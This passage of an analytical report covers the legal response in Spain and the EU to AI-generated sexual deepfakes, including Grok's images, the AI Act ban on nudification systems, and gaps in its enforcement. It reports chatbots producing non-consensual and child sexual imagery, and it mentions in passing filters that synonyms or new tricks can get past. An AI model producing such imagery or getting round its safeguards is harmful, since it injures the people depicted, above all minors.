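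Going to a judge so quickly made sense because prosecutors cannot impose precautionary measures, such as blocking content, under the statute. They can only make inquiries for six months, or longer with the Attorney General's permission. The youth minister, Sira Rego, had wanted the AEPD to suspend TikTok altogether. The agency refused and limited itself to specific content, according to El Plural's *TikTok esquiva el bloqueo en España pese a las denuncias* (2026). The agency said it could not close the platform and passed the case to Ireland and Brussels.

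### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict a company under article 31 bis of Spain's Penal Code, a prosecutor must show that a manager or representative committed the offence on the company's behalf and for its benefit, or that an employee did so because managers had seriously failed to supervise. Customers' use of its service to commit a crime is not enough. A company can escape liability if it had an effective system for preventing such crimes. TikTok's reply about robust systems sounds similar to that defence.

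The ministries argued that companies could be liable both for offering AI tools that generate sexual images of minors and for allowing and encouraging their spread, whether intentionally or through negligence. The negligence argument is weak because Spanish law punishes negligence only where the criminal code expressly provides for it, and article 189 does not do so for these offences. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of what people inside a company knew, such as internal warnings they ignored.

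EU law also makes prosecution harder. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a company that hosts users' content is liable for it only if it knows the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. This protects TikTok and Instagram unless someone can show that they ignored warnings about particular videos. The protection applies less clearly to X, because its own chatbot, Grok, produced the pictures. X is therefore probably the easiest of the three to prosecute, though Spain's only known case since February is against TikTok. French prosecutors are investigating X for possible complicity in the possession and distribution of child pornography, and summoned Musk to testify.

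Spain has even less room to act through regulation than through criminal law. Under the DSA, the Commission shares the supervision of very large platforms with the country where each has its EU base, which for Meta and X is Ireland. Meta's representative told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados that national law should not duplicate EU rules and should deal with companies established in the country concerned. Meta has an obvious interest in that view, but a Spanish bill to apply the DSA, published by the Congreso, has much the same limit because its penalties cover providers under Spanish jurisdiction. The July agreement might therefore have failed in practice, since the CNMC would have had little power over a platform in Dublin that refused to show it anything. An EU-wide minimum age would avoid this problem, which gave Sánchez one reason to welcome the Commission's proposal.

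### Musk, Durov and the home computer

Musk responded to the Dubai speech with an insult, calling Sánchez "a tyrant and traitor to the people of Spain", according to Fox News' *Spain’s Pedro Sanchez vows crackdown on social media at World Government Summit*. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, called the plans dangerous and a threat to internet freedom, as Spain in English's *Spain asks prosecutors to investigate X, Meta & TikTok* (2026) reported. Sánchez answered with a play on a line that people often misattribute to Don Quixote: "Let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho."

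Both men had something to lose, since Musk owns the service behind the Grok images and the Almendralejo boys had used a bot on Durov's Telegram. But Sánchez's joke did not answer the serious version of Durov's objection. The Dubai plan covered content that is "considered hateful" as well as content that breaks the law. An executive who risks prosecution for leaving a post up, and nothing for taking it down, will tend to remove lawful posts too. This hardly matters for child sexual abuse material, because almost none of it is lawful. The danger is in applying the same liability to political speech, where it is much harder to tell lawful posts from unlawful ones.

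Ara raises a different problem. Anyone with a suitable computer can download Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and use it offline to make sexual images of a child from a few Instagram photographs. No platform controls the program. New images are also harder to detect. PhotoDNA, the standard tool, turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of known abuse material, so it cannot recognise a newly made deepfake. Other systems add AI classifiers to find new material, but they work only where a company runs them.

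Ara still thinks it reasonable to pursue the platforms, because they put such tools one click away from hundreds of millions of users. The ministries similarly argue that Grok removed the need for specialist software and that social networks can spread the images to millions of people. This argument is convincing for schoolchildren, who mostly use whatever their phones offer. But pursuing the platforms does not help against an adult who makes the images on a home computer and keeps them there. Article 189 already makes this a crime if the images show a minor, but the police would first have to find the computer.

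## Banning the AI systems that make the images

In January 2026 Sánchez's government proposed an EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The ban would be added to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. A company would then break the law by offering such a system, whether or not anyone shared the images. Punishing a boy for sharing a fake nude does not stop other people from using the app that made it.

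Until then, EU law had treated deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency rules, according to Euronews (2026). AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, supported a ban because national laws on digital sexual violence varied widely and because the AI Act could hold suppliers and users of the AI systems accountable.

### Who proposed the ban?

The ban became law through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the package in late 2025, before the Grok images, to make the Act easier for businesses, according to its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The proposal did not include the ban.

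Spain proposed the ban in January in response to Grok, France supported it, and the EU had backed it by mid-March, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, released its position on 13 March. Committees of the European Parliament backed their own version on 18 March by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions, as Statement's *EU crackdown on ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reported. Negotiators agreed on a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it in June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, but the ban did not apply until 2 December, three days after Sánchez lost the election.

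Other accounts of the ban leave out Spain. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped to steer the Omnibus through. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the June vote, McNamara said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". The Greens said in a statement on the day the ban began that they too had fought for it for a long time (Grüne, 2026).

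It is unclear from the dates whether Parliament or the Council backed a ban first. Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a similar ban before the Council did, which does not fit the committee vote of 18 March unless it refers to an earlier draft. Spain was one of many governments working on the text, and the Council of the EU (2026) had collected comments and drafting suggestions from 21 of them by early March. Spain probably deserves much of the credit for getting the ban into the Council's position, but La Moncloa's headline that the EU had agreed to "Spain's proposal" overstates Spain's role, because Parliament also wanted a ban and had to approve the final wording.

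### What the law prohibits

The European Union's Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two prohibited practices to Article 5. Point (ba) prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's consent. Point (bb) prohibits supplying or using a system that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material.

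Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Posing for a photograph, even a nude one, does not count as consent to an AI version of it. Point (bb) has no consent clause and makes an exception only where national law gives someone, such as a police officer investigating a crime or a tester checking a system's safeguards, the right to produce the material.

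The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limit "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover realistic pictures of a partly undressed adult that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. This is a large gap, because a system that only put adults in revealing clothing, as many users had asked Grok to do, would probably be legal.

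The ban applies to providers, who put an AI system on the EU market or into service, and deployers, who use one professionally. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to make the prohibited material, or if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by deliberately using a system to make the material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation.

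The recitals list possible safeguards for a general-purpose system: removing sexual material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering prompts and finished images, detecting abusive users and acting on reports. A provider does not need all of them, but its measures must match the state of the art, and it must correct failures that it observes or users report.

The Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

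The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000, not €35 million.

### Three systems under the ban

A dedicated nudification app is the simplest case. Its intended purpose is to undress people, so the provider can stay within the law only with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box in which the user vouches for that consent is not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the leading sites rely on such a box, and summarises an audit by the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the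 ten most popular sites. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The images were not prohibited material because the woman did not exist, but the test shows that the sites did not check who was in the picture.

The ban would have applied only to the app's provider, not to the boys in Almendralejo, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

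A general chatbot with weak safeguards needs more analysis because nobody designed it to make nudes. The authority must first show that nudes are a foreseeable and reproducible result, which is easy if ordinary users can upload a photograph, type a short request and get a nude most of the time. It must then examine the safeguards. A chatbot that refuses the word "naked" but accepts an obvious synonym would probably fail, since providers must account for foreseeable ways around their filters. Charging for the feature, as X did at first with Grok, does not prevent the images. A company that reliably blocks nudes has probably complied even if one expert breaks through with a new trick, provided it then repairs the fault. For a chatbot inside a platform as large as X, the AI Office would decide, and Spain could only ask it to act. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it would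 do so.

In the third case, a man downloads an open image model and makes fake nudes of a neighbour on his own computer. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, so anyone who publishes a ready-to-use open system must also take reasonable precautions. But the Act distinguishes between an AI *system* and the model inside it, and a developer who releases only the model could argue that Article 5 does not apply. If users have to retrain the model before it makes nudes, the developer can also argue that the retraining is a significant technical modification. Someone who retrains the model to make nudes and publishes it as a working tool has a much weaker defence.

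The ban does not cover personal use, so it does not close the gap in criminal law for fake nudes of adults that nobody shares. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open models explicitly. That would put more pressure on the people who publish these models, but it would not remove copies already on private computers.

### Two Spanish bills alongside the ban

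Sánchez's government also wanted to give people more control over AI copies of themselves under civil law. The cabinet approved a draft law on honour, privacy and image in January 2026 and sent it to Congress on 7 July, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026). Bolaños, the justice minister, said the aim was to give people back power over their own image.

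The bill would treat using AI to imitate someone's face or voice without permission as an unlawful intrusion. Advertisers who cloned an actor's voice could be liable, as well as those who made fake nudes. Young people could consent to the use of their image from age 16. Satire and fiction about public figures would remain lawful if the author clearly labelled the AI material.

For an adult victim, a civil claim has an advantage over the criminal offences because the courts presume harm once she proves an unlawful intrusion under the existing 1982 law on honour and image. She can seek compensation and an order to stop the intrusion. But she usually has to pay a lawyer first, and a claim is less useful against an anonymous account because she has to know whom to sue.

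The other bill, on the governance of AI, dealt with enforcement. The AI Act leaves member states to choose their authorities and lay down detailed rules on penalties. The 2026 bill grew out of a draft that the cabinet approved in March 2025. That draft set fines for prohibited practices at between €7.5 million and €35 million, or between 2% and 7% of worldwide turnover, with lower amounts possible for small firms. It divided supervision of the prohibited practices among several bodies. The AEPD, for instance, would handle biometric systems, while the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) would handle practices that no other body covered, which would have included nudification apps.

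Neither bill appears to have become law before parliament was dissolved in October 2026. The honour bill had been in Congress for only three months, mostly during the summer recess, so it almost certainly lapsed. The governance bill would have lapsed too. The EU ban does not depend on either bill, because an EU regulation applies directly in Spain. But without a Spanish law on penalties and procedure, a company fined by AESIA would have an extra argument against the fine in court.

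### Vague lines, satire and foreign suppliers

Any image model that can generate a realistic human body can in principle generate a nude, and the regulation expressly allows companies to develop that ability. Whether a product is legal therefore depends on words such as "foreseeable" and "adequate". The wording is also inconsistent, since the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals also accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts might meet the looser standard, but it would let through 10,000 images for every million attempts.

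The Commission can reply that a fixed list of technical measures would soon be out of date. It published draft guidelines only on the day the ban began and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they knew how the Commission would interpret the law. Joana Soares had already warned after the June vote that procedures were unclear (Soares, in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). This uncertainty makes compliance difficult for the maker of a general image editor, but it does not excuse a site that advertises undressing women.

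The risk to legitimate editing looks small. The ban does not cover changing the background or brightness of an existing nude, since neither exposes more of the body. The recitals also exempt virtual fitting rooms that leave intimate parts covered. Medical images are lawful with the patient's consent, or without it in an emergency.

Satire is a harder case because the ban has no specific exception for it, though cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are not covered. A realistic fake nude of a prime minister is prohibited even if everyone understands the joke, and labelling it under the Spanish honour bill would not have made it lawful to offer a system for producing it. The EU argues in the recitals that the ban interferes with free expression only in a narrow area, realistic sexual depictions without consent. This is a fair answer, because satirists can still mock a politician in many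 other ways, and a label does little for the person depicted.

The ban is weakest against suppliers outside the EU. The AI Act applies to them if they offer their systems on the EU market (text in Osborne Clarke, 2026), but an authority still has to find them, which the AEPD failed to do with ClothOff. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten biggest sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban. Together the ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. The one that seemed to have gone offline operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is only one case, but it fits the suspicion that the ban works best on companies within reach of a European authority.

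Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. One day is too short to judge any law, but the sites had had since July to prepare. The ten sites are also only part of the market. Pinto (2026), in *UE proíbe ferramentas de IA que criam imagens íntimas falsas sem consentimento*, reported that a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181.

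A more promising approach is to place duties on the companies that bring these sites customers and money. Shultz and Heumann's group proposes duties for app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars. It also wants the ban to cover "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app beside a named woman's portrait and biography. The researchers found 22 MEPs on such pages. The present ban may well not cover gateway sites, because they don't supply an AI system.

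The Commission has begun with the larger intermediaries, which, unlike the apps' owners, have known addresses and a lot of European business to lose. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading.
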